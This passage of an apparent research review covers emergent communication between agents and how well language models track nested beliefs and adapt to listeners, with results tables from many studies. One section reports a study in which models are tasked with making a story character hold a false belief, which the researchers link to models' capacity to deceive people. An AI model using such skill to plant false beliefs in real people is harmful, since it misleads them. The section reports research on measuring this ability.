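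| Reasoning | All games | Similar colours | Similar colours, learned partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90.1 | 53.0 | |
| **Speaker only** | 90.6 | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| **Both, RSA** | 90.7 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| **Both, iterated best response** | 95.6 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| **Both, game theory** | 98.8 | 94.0 | 69.9 |

Reasoning barely helped when only one side did it. The speaker sometimes found a useful new message, but the listener, acting on habit, was not sensitive enough to pick up the difference. When both sides reasoned, they could give such messages a meaning. For example, the speaker began to use *okdcc* for some white objects instead of the message it also used for yellow ones.

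But reasoning on both sides was not enough, since RSA did no better than the one-sided speaker. Similar objects led to similar messages, and RSA's graded choices did little to separate them. Iterated best response made the agents commit to a single choice. Two rounds of it worked about as well as continuing until nothing changed.

### When the partner is different

In the obverter method, a speaker uses its own decoder as its model of the listener, so it will choose messages badly if the listener decodes them differently. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents must perform the same task and have the same architecture. Their two agents started with different random settings, but training each on the other's messages made them more alike. The researchers did not test either agent with one it had not trained with.

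The last column of the table above shows that even small differences between the learned models and the real agents matter. Their outputs were about 97% similar, but the game-theoretic method lost 24 percentage points and iterated best response lost 12. Both methods still beat the agents' trained habits, so an imperfect listener model can help, though much less than a perfect one.

In *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021) paired a speaker with unfamiliar listeners and let it learn about them during play. The agents used photo captions in English and nine other languages rather than inventing their own language. Each listener had a different mix of vocabulary, so one might have many Greek words but few English ones. The listener had to pick a target out of ten similar photos, and the speaker had 50 possible descriptions of that target, five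 in each language.

The speaker's listener model is a second neural network that learns to imitate the listener. Training with 80 other listeners gives this network a good starting point, from which five small adjustments should turn it into a rough copy of a new one. In each session of 20 games, the speaker

1. predicts which photo the listener would pick after each of the 50 descriptions;
2. sends the description most likely to lead to the target;
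3. uses the listener's choices so far to update its predictions for the next game.

| Speaker's listener model | Games won |
|---|---|
| **None** | 37.38% |
| **Fixed copy of a listener from the speaker's own training** | 42.83% |
| **Learns to imitate the current listener** | 58.19% |
| **The current listener itself** | 91.20% |

This confirms the objection. A fixed model of a familiar listener was only slightly better than no model, even though the right descriptions were usually available. Learning about the actual listener closed about a third of the gap between the fixed model and a perfect one. The speaker's imitation of the listener also became more accurate during each session, so the speaker was adapting to its partner. However, Zhu and colleagues gave the imitating network the same architecture as the listeners, which a real speaker could not count on.

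They also tested the method in a simulated home, where the speaker could give instructions for a whole task or for one action at a time. The method generally did better than choosing instructions at random, and it used shorter instructions. The advantage disappeared when the penalty for length was so high that the speaker almost always described the whole task at once.

### How inference becomes convention

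Partners who keep talking may eventually settle on fixed meanings, but it is hard to explain how they could do so by reasoning about each other. Suppose a child is learning words from an adult. If the adult chooses words only by predicting how the child will interpret them, the words reflect what the child believes and not the adult's language, so the child has nothing to learn from them.

In 2013, Smith, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, avoided this problem with a useful mistake. Each of their agents assumes that there is one correct lexicon and that everyone else already knows it. An agent that has seen words *w* used for objects *o* updates its beliefs by

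$$P(\text{lexicon}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{lexicon})\prod_i P_S(w_i\mid o_i,\text{lexicon})$$

The last term is the probability that a speaker who knew that lexicon and reasoned pragmatically would have chosen that word for that object.

For example, suppose "fep" and "zot" each mean either a circle or a square, with all four combinations equally likely. The listener sees the speaker use "fep" for the circle.

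| Possible lexicon | Probability of "fep" for the circle | Probability of the lexicon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **"fep" is the circle, "zot" the square** | 1 | 0.50 |
| **"fep" is the square, "zot" the circle** | 0 | 0 |
| **Both words mean the circle** | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Both words mean the square** | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If both words meant the square, the speaker would have no suitable word for the circle, so in the table the speaker picks one at random. The rows add up to a 75% chance, from the listener's perspective, that "fep" means the circle. The probability that "zot" means the square has also risen to 75%, although nobody has used that word. If the listener later acts on this belief, the speaker may take that as evidence of the correct lexicon. In Smith and colleagues' simulations, pairs started at chance and usually agreed on a code within a few dozen turns, even though no correct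 lexicon existed at the start.

The same process can turn an implicature into a literal meaning. "Lee got the car to stop" suggests that Lee did something unusual, because "Lee stopped the car" would have been easier to say. Smith and colleagues simulated this with a short word, a long word, a common object and a rare one. Before they had any evidence about the lexicon, speakers used the short word for the common object 88% of the time and for the rare object 46% of the time. Their partners mistook this slight preference for knowledge of the language, which strengthened the preference. After 30 turns, nearly 70% of pairs used the short word for the common object and the long word for the rare one, even when tested with objects that were equally common. Fewer than 20% had settled on the reverse.

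An agent that hears "some" used only for "some but not all" need not conclude that this is the word's literal meaning. If it recognises that a pragmatic speaker would use "some" this way even if the literal meaning included "all", it can keep that possibility open.

### One partner or a whole community

People often agree on meanings with one person that would baffle everyone else. In experiments with abstract shapes, a speaker may start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and soon need only "martini". With a new partner, speakers go back to longer descriptions. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *From Partners to Populations*, explain this with a model that has two levels:

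$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\propto P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

Here φ<sub>k</sub> is what words mean to partner *k*, Θ is what they tend to mean in the community, and *D<sub>k</sub>* is the record of exchanges with that partner. When one partner uses a word in an unusual way, the speaker mostly changes its beliefs about that partner. If several partners use the word in the same way, the speaker starts to expect strangers to use it that way too.

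The model also explains why first descriptions are long. Suppose a speaker thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of indicating the right object. One word alone would mislead the listener 45% of the time, but using both would mislead him only about 20% of the time, because he ignores them if they conflict. As the speaker learns what the listener understands, the second word stops being worth the effort.

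Hawkins and colleagues simulated groups of four agents, in which each agent talked to the other three in turn. When agents used one lexicon for everybody, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after a change of partner, because agents carried over habits that their new partners didn't share. When they kept a separate lexicon for each partner, they had to start again with each new partner. Agents that combined a shared lexicon with partner-specific ones adapted to each partner while the whole group gradually converged.

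In an experiment with 92 people in groups of four, people shortened their descriptions while working with one partner and lengthened them again when they switched to another. Their first descriptions also became shorter with each new partner, and people who were not currently talking to each other increasingly used the same words. Only the two-level model predicted this whole pattern.

### Conventions among neural agents in 2026

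The agents in *From Partners to Populations* reason explicitly about lexicons. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* that neural networks can reach shared conventions without such reasoning. Two agents from a larger population meet, and the speaker uses one of 100 symbols to indicate an image. The listener learns to pick the right image and to imitate the speaker, becoming more likely to use the same symbol in that situation. Each agent uses the same networks for speaking and listening and learns only from its own encounters.

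The table compares these agents with two alternatives in populations of ten. Agreement is the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene.

| Population | Two images: success | Two images: agreement | Ten faces: success | Ten faces: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents swap roles and imitate** | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| **Agents swap roles but do not imitate** | 99.1% | 53.8% | 98.6% | 68.4% |
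| **Half always speak, half always listen** | 97.9% | 1.6% | 88.5% | 13.8% |

Agents in fixed roles could therefore communicate well without sharing a language. Each speaker used its own set of symbols, and the listeners learned them all as one larger vocabulary. The listeners were not modelling individual speakers, since they received only the images and the symbol, with nothing to identify who had sent it. Adding imitation to the fixed-role population raised agreement on faces only to 18.9%. Swapping roles made a bigger difference, because an agent that had learned a symbol as a listener could use it as a speaker.

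The method also worked in larger populations. With two images and about 100,000 encounters per agent, agreement stayed between 91% and 92% whether there were 10, 100 or 1,000 agents, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. In a separate game with colours, newcomers needed about 10,000 encounters to learn a language that had developed without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 to learn one that had developed with strong imitation. More consistent languages had fewer symbols to learn.

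Toquebiau and colleagues' agents don't model a particular partner. A speaker chooses a symbol by using its own networks to compare how well the symbol fits the target and the other images, much as an obverter speaker uses its own decoder. In a game with ten everyday photos, removing this comparison reduced success from 96.5% to 9.7%, no better than guessing.

### What was built in and what emerged

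Yuan and colleagues' claim that their agents learn to read between the lines without hand-designed rules is partly true. Nobody told the student that "blue" should mean the blue sphere, but the researchers programmed the teacher to predict the student's beliefs and wrote Bayes' rule into how both agents update their own. The other studies have a similar mix of learned and built-in abilities.

| Study | What the designers built in | What the agents learned |
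|---|---|---|
| **Choi and colleagues** | The speaker's use of its own decoder; a mix of objects that made shape as well as colour important | A shared code with parts for shape and colour |
| **Yuan and colleagues** | A model of the student's beliefs; Bayes' rule; access to the true beliefs in training | What the messages mean, and how to interpret ambiguous ones |
| **Kang and colleagues** | Rules for reasoning about the partner, added after training | The original code |
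| **Zhu and colleagues** | A network for imitating the listener; captions in human languages | Which descriptions a new listener understands |
| **Toquebiau and colleagues** | Swapping roles; imitation; shared networks for speaking and listening | A common vocabulary |

The mix of objects in the first row affected what the agents described. When Choi and colleagues chose the objects at random, their agents described only colour, which was enough to win about 90% of games.

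Codes, conventions and some pragmatic inferences emerged in these experiments, but the means of modelling a listener did not. Training for success alone might still produce a listener model, since none of the studies looked for one in agents that had not been given one. Zhu and colleagues' listeners would be a good way to test this. If a speaker trained only to win switched from English to Greek after a few failures, and only with listeners who knew Greek, it would be using information about the listener that it had not been told to collect.

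## How well can language models follow nested beliefs?

The agents in the last section had a built-in way to model their listeners. Most language models don't, but they may have learned to track beliefs from their training text, in which people constantly describe what others think. Researchers usually test this by telling a model a story and asking what the characters believe.

### The false-belief test

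The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test for children in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look. To answer "the basket", the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. Children learn to do this between the ages of four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

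In 1985 Perner and Wimmer added a second order, a belief about a belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. Sally knows it is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket. Later tests nest the beliefs more deeply, and people find them harder. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) tested 110 adolescents and young adults, who understood the third, fourth and fifth levels less well than the first two.

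Language models soon did well on such tests. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 identified false beliefs at least as well as a sample of 1,907 people. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on inferences the researchers classed as sixth-order.

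But the models may have seen the classic stories in training. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details in them that should change the answer. In one story, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still said that the person would expect chocolate. Other researchers replied that the model had failed to infer that the person could see into a transparent bag, rather than failing to infer what the person would believe after seeing the popcorn. When they stated that the person could see inside, many of the errors disappeared.

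Newer models are harder to fool. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, on newly written stories. The models made only one mistake on the first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and did well on most of the altered stories. Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude said Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but changed its answer when asked why.

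Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, apparently because Adu would see the flower as soon as he came back. They concluded that reasoning helps models reach the right answer more reliably, but probably does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

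### Four beliefs, one event

More nested beliefs don't always make a question harder. Shanshan You, Zhengqi Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four were in the room when someone last moved the cake, and all saw each other there, the answer is wherever it went, so a reader needs to remember only that one event.

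The same question is much harder if the four leave one at a time. In the following story, each person moves the cake and then leaves, except Amy, who moves it and stays.

| Event | Who sees it | The question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Dan puts the cake on the table** | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? |
| **2. Carol moves it to the fridge** | Amy, Ben, Carol | Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? |
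| **3. Ben moves it to the cupboard** | Amy, Ben | Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? |
| **4. Amy moves it to the oven** | Amy | Where does Amy think it is? |

You and colleagues define a question's effective order by shortening it in this way. For each shortened version, they find the latest event that settles the answer, and then count the different events:

$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \dots, s_k\}| \le k$$

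Here *k* is the number of nested beliefs and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the event that determines the answer to the question containing only the first *j* names. *r* is 4 in the table and 1 when everyone watches the last move together.

Shortcuts can remain even when the effective order is high. The answer in the table, "on the table", is also what Dan believes, so a reader could ignore the other three people and still be right. This shortcut would fail if Dan secretly came back and looked in the oven. He would then know where the cake was, but Amy would still think that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan thinks it is on the table.

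### Auditing the older tests

You and colleagues calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three published tests.

| Test | Nested beliefs | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ToMi** | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| **ExploreToM** | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| **Hi-ToM** | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions required four different events, and 89 required no more than two. In most cases where a layer added nothing, the extra person had seen the same event as somebody else. In others, people had missed different parts of the story, but the object had not moved in between. In the rest, a character announced the belief. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a question with fewer layers or the object's real location. A more basic fault is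 that Hi-ToM presents every question in two formats, and for 55 of the fourth-order questions the two versions have different official answers.

Street and colleagues' test has a similar problem. They count the person answering and each mental-state verb as a level, so their sixth level contains only three or four nested states. You and colleagues found that its average effective order was 2.00, although they relied on a language model to label the events in the stories. GPT-4's "sixth-order" success is therefore weak evidence of how many separate perspectives it can track.

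### Harder questions

HOPTOM is You and colleagues' attempt at a better test. They decided who would see what before writing any of the stories. They made 100 situations and wrote each as both a story and a dialogue. Each version has five questions, one for each order from first to fifth, and every question has full effective order. There are also four control questions that take less reasoning to answer. The table shows the percentage of full-order questions that four models answered correctly without extended thinking. The last row shows results for 20 people who answered questions about three of the stories.

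| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| **Average of the models** | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| **People** | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

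The models outperformed people, but the conditions were unequal because the people could not reread the stories while answering. They got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, so they had probably forgotten much of what happened. Their results do show how much shortcuts can inflate a score. They answered 41.7% of the fourth-order control questions correctly.

The models' low scores also depended on how they answered. With extended thinking, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The format mattered even more for Claude Opus 5.5, whose score across the full-order story questions rose from 35.2% to 89.2% when it could choose from seven options instead of writing its own answer. GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but a gain this large makes it hard to say how well Claude follows nested beliefs.

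At fourth order, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B, both smaller models with downloadable weights, were correct answers to a shorter question. In the cake story, this would mean answering "the fridge", as if the question had stopped at Carol. To find out what these answers depended on, You and colleagues blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time. When an answer was right, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question typically cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. When a model had answered a shorter question, hiding that same paragraph made almost no difference, and the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually mattered most, which indicates that the model had used the wrong event.

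### Keeping a record of who saw what

HOPTRACE, the remedy proposed by You and colleagues, divides the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and records each event, including who saw it, who knew that they had seen it, and whose own belief changed. To answer a question, the program takes the first person named in it and searches backwards from the end of the story for the latest event that settles that person's belief. It then repeats the search from the end with the first two names, adding one name each time until it reaches the full question.

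On the story half of HOPTOM, this method averaged 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, compared with 48.3% and 42.5% for the best of the other prompting methods. With extended thinking, it reached 83.2% and 85.8%. Methods that call the model repeatedly used 20 to 39 times as much text as this one.

Using a plain list of who was present as the record lowered the score by 23.5 percentage points, because such a list doesn't show whether people watched together or someone watched in secret. Replacing the fresh search for each set of names with a chain of lookups, each starting from the event found by the last, lowered the score by 39.9 points.

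When the researchers supplied correct records for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly. The perfect score is unsurprising because the program uses the same rule that defines the right answers, but it does show that the remaining mistakes on those questions came from the model's records. A system that has to follow a long conversation could use a similar record, provided it notices who has heard what.

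### Arranging what people see

Besides reporting beliefs, a speaker has to choose actions that lead the listener to the right ones. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested this without conversation in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by reversing the Sally-Anne test. They asked models to make Sally look in the wrong place, rather than asking where she will look.

In one practice example for the human participants, the goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is really in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. One solution is to

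1. move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there;
2. move Olivia to the cafeteria;
3. move the laptop to reception while she is away.

The main test had 600 tasks, with beliefs up to second order and as many as three sets of goals to achieve at once. GPT-5 succeeded in 79.5% of the 440 tasks whose goals could include a false belief, and people in 54.8%. The comparison is approximate because the people had passed two practice tasks and used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked in text. People's success varied less between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

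Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with the same result, and asked the models about every belief and location in it. If question-answering measures the same ability as the tasks, models should do better on tasks whose questions they answered correctly. Their counts for the false-belief tasks give the following percentages.

| | All questions right | Goals achieved | Goals achieved when all questions were right | Goals achieved when at least one was wrong |
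|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 80.7 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 30.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 80.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 84.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |

Models' answers to the questions were a poor guide to whether they would achieve their goals. Gemini answered best and achieved the fewest goals of the four models. A wrong answer moderately predicted failure for Sonnet and Gemini, but GPT-5 still achieved its goals in nearly three-quarters of the tasks where it gave a wrong answer. Slater and colleagues are unsure why, and suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that involve acting.

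Like people, all the models did better when the goal involved only true beliefs. The researchers see this as a good sign for safety, because it suggests models may be worse at deceiving people than at informing them. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested. Real people are also harder to manage than these characters, who go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they see.

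### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind tests are "broken" for language models because they measure only whether a model can predict what someone will do, which they call literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to a particular partner, as a player must in the word game Decrypto. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume a language model with literal theory of mind also has functional theory of mind. We can usually assume this of people, since someone who knows what you are about to do will normally act on it.

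Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. They measured adaptation by the average regret per round,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the model's score in round *t*, *r<sub>t</sub>*<sup>*</sup> is the best possible player's score, and *T* is the number of rounds. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, so a player who picks at random has a regret of about 1. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Meta's Llama 2 70B was right 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97. A simple program that learned from the previous round had a regret of 0.08.

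The models in that experiment clearly failed to use information they had when choosing what to do, but those models are now old. Prompting may also explain part of the failure. Mu and colleagues' agents, described earlier, had to predict their partner's move before choosing their own, and they coordinated perfectly when they had the right model of the partner.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models, including GPT-5.4. In its tasks, two or more agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. In one case, an agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one. On the hard tasks, the seven models tested answered an average of 45.0% of questions about each other's knowledge correctly, but none completed any task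 on every one of three attempts.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. Success in all three attempts is a much stricter measure than average accuracy, although the models' average success in single attempts was also low, at 3% to 8%. More importantly, the researchers generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% in single attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so the gap was reversed. The evidence therefore supports Riemer and colleagues' claim that answering and acting are different abilities, but it does not show that acting is always weaker.

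### Is there a theory behind the answers?

A model could answer and act well without a theory of mind in the strict sense of a single account of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone with such an account should apply it in new settings and be able to use it both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for such an account with two small imaginary worlds.

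In the first world, a character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he likes only some fruit. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open, and its answers mostly fitted a model of human reasoning in which he walks to the basket only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes. The second world has the same structure, but the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and film genres replace the fruit.

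GPT-4o's answers should have matched closely across the two worlds if it used one theory for both, but its predictions of the character's actions correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78, but those about desires correlated at just 0.18. Within each world, it also inferred beliefs and desires that would not have led it to predict the action it was explaining.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. People might also treat a long wait differently from a short walk, so a perfect match between the worlds may be too much to expect. The inconsistency within each world is harder to dismiss. But the researchers tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so we can't infer from the result whether newer models have the same weakness.

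### Shared components

If a model interprets implicatures by reasoning about what the speaker believes, then pragmatic tasks and theory-of-mind tasks should depend on some of the same components inside the model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 48 models on the two kinds of task and found a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language ability did.

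They then looked for the components in 20 models, using pairs of stories that differ mainly in whether they involve a mind. For example, one story is about a man who doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and another is about a printed bus timetable that is out of date. Both contain false information, but only the first contains a false belief. The researchers switched off the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the model.

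Scores fell on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks, and they fell further than when the researchers switched off an equal number of units that had shown little difference. Scores on basic language tests did not clearly fall. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that some of the same units contribute to both abilities.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They had also predicted clearly more damage to pragmatic scores than to basic language scores, but the data did not confirm this. Results differed between sets of stories, and the set about what speakers intend to communicate did not produce the expected pattern, although it should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. Switching off the units found with two of the other sets also made models worse at tracking objects as they move. The shared components may therefore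 do something more general than represent minds, such as tracking where objects are, which a reader also needs to do to follow the story of Sally's marble.

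## Do language models use a model of the listener when they speak?

Language models can often work out what a character in a story believes, but Riemer and colleagues warned that predicting a partner is not the same as adapting to one. A speaker has to choose words that a particular listener will interpret correctly, without first being asked what that listener believes. The polite remarks described earlier don't show whether models do this, because a model might produce them only because people do. Several researchers have therefore used games in which a message works only if the listener interprets it as the speaker intended.

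### Judging a sentence and producing one

Someone who asks "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king. Most people would recognise "There is no king of France" as a good reply, but to give that reply, a speaker has to notice the mistake unaided and decide to correct it instead of answering. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested models as both judges and producers of language, using three kinds of task.

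In the fairest comparison, fourteen models read short German stories and chose between two options both as speakers and as judges. As speakers, they completed a sentence with one of two words, such as "the" or "a", and as judges they decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. For example, "a sun" is odd because it suggests there are several. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from six models that nearly always followed the required format.

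| | Judging | Completing |
|---|---|---|
| **Mixtral-8x7B** | 100 | 78 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 96 | 60 |
| **GPT-4o** | 92 | 67 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 99 | 97 |
| **GPT-5** | 86 | 100 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 82 | 100 |

Ten of the 14 models were better at judging sentences than at completing them, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the table, were better at completing them. Judging a sentence correctly did not make a model more likely to complete it correctly. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had judged wrongly. Many models preferred "a", perhaps because the story had just used it. This preference may explain the result, since those models completed the sentence correctly whenever "a" was the right word, however they had judged the alternative.

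The results of the other two tasks are less clear. In one, models judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements or, as speakers, supplied a word missing from the conclusion. Only six of the 14 models were better judges than speakers, and several often failed to answer in the required format. The other task used politically sensitive questions that contained a false assumption. As a speaker, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption only 2% of the time. As a judge, it labeled 33% of answers correctly, no better than guessing among the three available labels. The evidence of a gap is stronger for GPT-4o, though only on a second set of such questions, where it judged 63% of answers correctly but rejected only 38% of the false assumptions as a speaker.

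These results show that a model can recognise good wording and still fail to produce it. They don't show whether it models a listener, because the right answer was the same whoever was reading. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) came closer to testing this by comparing Llama 3 8B with an RSA speaker, which prefers short descriptions that single out the right object. The model had to describe one of seven pieces of furniture. Its preferences correlated only weakly with the RSA speaker's (about 0.30), and it tended to favour full descriptions when shorter ones would have been enough. But the study covered only one small model and did not check whether people would have matched the RSA speaker any better.

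### A word game with an eavesdropper

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game for language models in which two partners try to understand each other while an opponent listens. The partners, Alice and Bob, share four numbered secret words. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and the opponent, Eve, separately guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. Eve never sees the secret words, but she can record which hints went with each number. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns.

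Suppose the secret words are

1. star
2. jazz
3. thunder
4. plane

In an earlier turn, Alice used "bass" for jazz, "storm" for thunder and "take-off" for plane. Her hints are now "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". Bob can match "Zeus" to thunder and "pilot" to plane, but "fusion" fits both jazz and star, since stars run on nuclear fusion. The code is therefore 1-3-4 or 2-3-4, and a literal listener would give each a probability of 0.50.

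Bob can do better by asking how Alice expected Eve to take the hints. Eve has seen "bass" used for word 2, so she may connect "fusion" with music. Suppose Alice thinks Eve will guess 2-3-4 with probability 0.60 and 1-3-4 with probability 0.10. "Fusion" would then be a dangerous hint for jazz but a fairly safe one for star. In Lupu and colleagues' version of RSA, Bob's belief is

$$P_{Bob}(m\mid u)\propto P_{L_0}(m\mid u)^{\lambda\beta}\,\big(1-P_{Eve}(m\mid u)\big)^{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

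Here *m* is the code and *u* is the set of hints. λ works like α in the earlier equations, while β and ε measure how much a misunderstanding or an interception would matter on this turn. The formula assumes that Alice has equally good hints for either code. If λ, β and ε are all 1, the code 1-3-4 gets 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and 2-3-4 gets 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Dividing by the total gives 1-3-4 a probability of 0.69.

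Bob has to reason at second order, about what Alice believes Eve believes, rather than about what Eve will actually guess. If Alice has not realised that "bass" revealed the musical theme, she will think "fusion" is equally safe for both codes. Bob then learns nothing from her choice and should stay at 0.50, even if Eve is about to guess 2-3-4. On the last turn, Bob can ignore Eve if she has not yet intercepted a code, because a single interception cannot lose the game.

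### Models, people and word lists

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same hints and the same guesses from Eve, but with a program in place of Bob.

| Who played Bob | Games won | Wrong guesses by Bob in ten games | Average turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person** | 40% | 11 | 6.9 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 17% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
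| **DeepSeek-R1** | 7% | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| **GPT-4o** | 3% | 17.3 | 5.2 |
| **Word embeddings (GloVe)** | 0% | 20 | 3.1 |

Only Claude came close to the people. Ten games is a small sample, and the people who wrote the hints knew a person would read them. This comparison also tests the models as Bob, the listener. They were even weaker as Alice, and Eve won most of the games in which models played every role.

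The program in the last row uses word embeddings, which place words that occur in similar contexts close together. As Alice, it picks a hint from the 16 words closest to the secret word. As Bob, it matches each hint to the nearest secret word. Two copies with the same embeddings never misunderstand each other, and pairs of these programs beat every language model that Lupu and colleagues tried in their games without people. But like the obverter agents described earlier, they simply assume that their partner is identical to them. The same program lost every game when the hints came from people. Even a partner that uses another set of embeddings can be too different. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest hint to "fire" in GloVe, but it isn't among the closest 1,000 in another set, Word2Vec.

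All these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still concludes that models lag behind people and word embeddings on key measures, but current models may well do better. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a belief-tracking test on which the best strict score in 2023 was 12.3. Several newer models score above 60, compared with 87.5 for people.

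### Asking Alice what Eve will guess

To test whether Alice could see the game from Eve's side, Lupu and colleagues also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess after giving their hints. Nearly all the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, predicted on almost every turn that Eve would find the right code. She did so about 52% of the time. The models predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the secret words made no difference.

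Llama 3.1 70B was the exception. It expected fewer interceptions but was worse than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess. These results are compatible because a model that always names the right code will predict Eve's guess correctly about 52% of the time without considering Eve.

When the models played Eve and then learned the secret words, most could tell that a second eavesdropper would not have known them. But as Alice, they answered as if Eve could see everything they saw. If they expected her to find the code, they should have given different hints. However, the question repeated the code and the models may have copied it, so their answers may not show what they expected when they chose the hints.

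### Predicting where a clue will land

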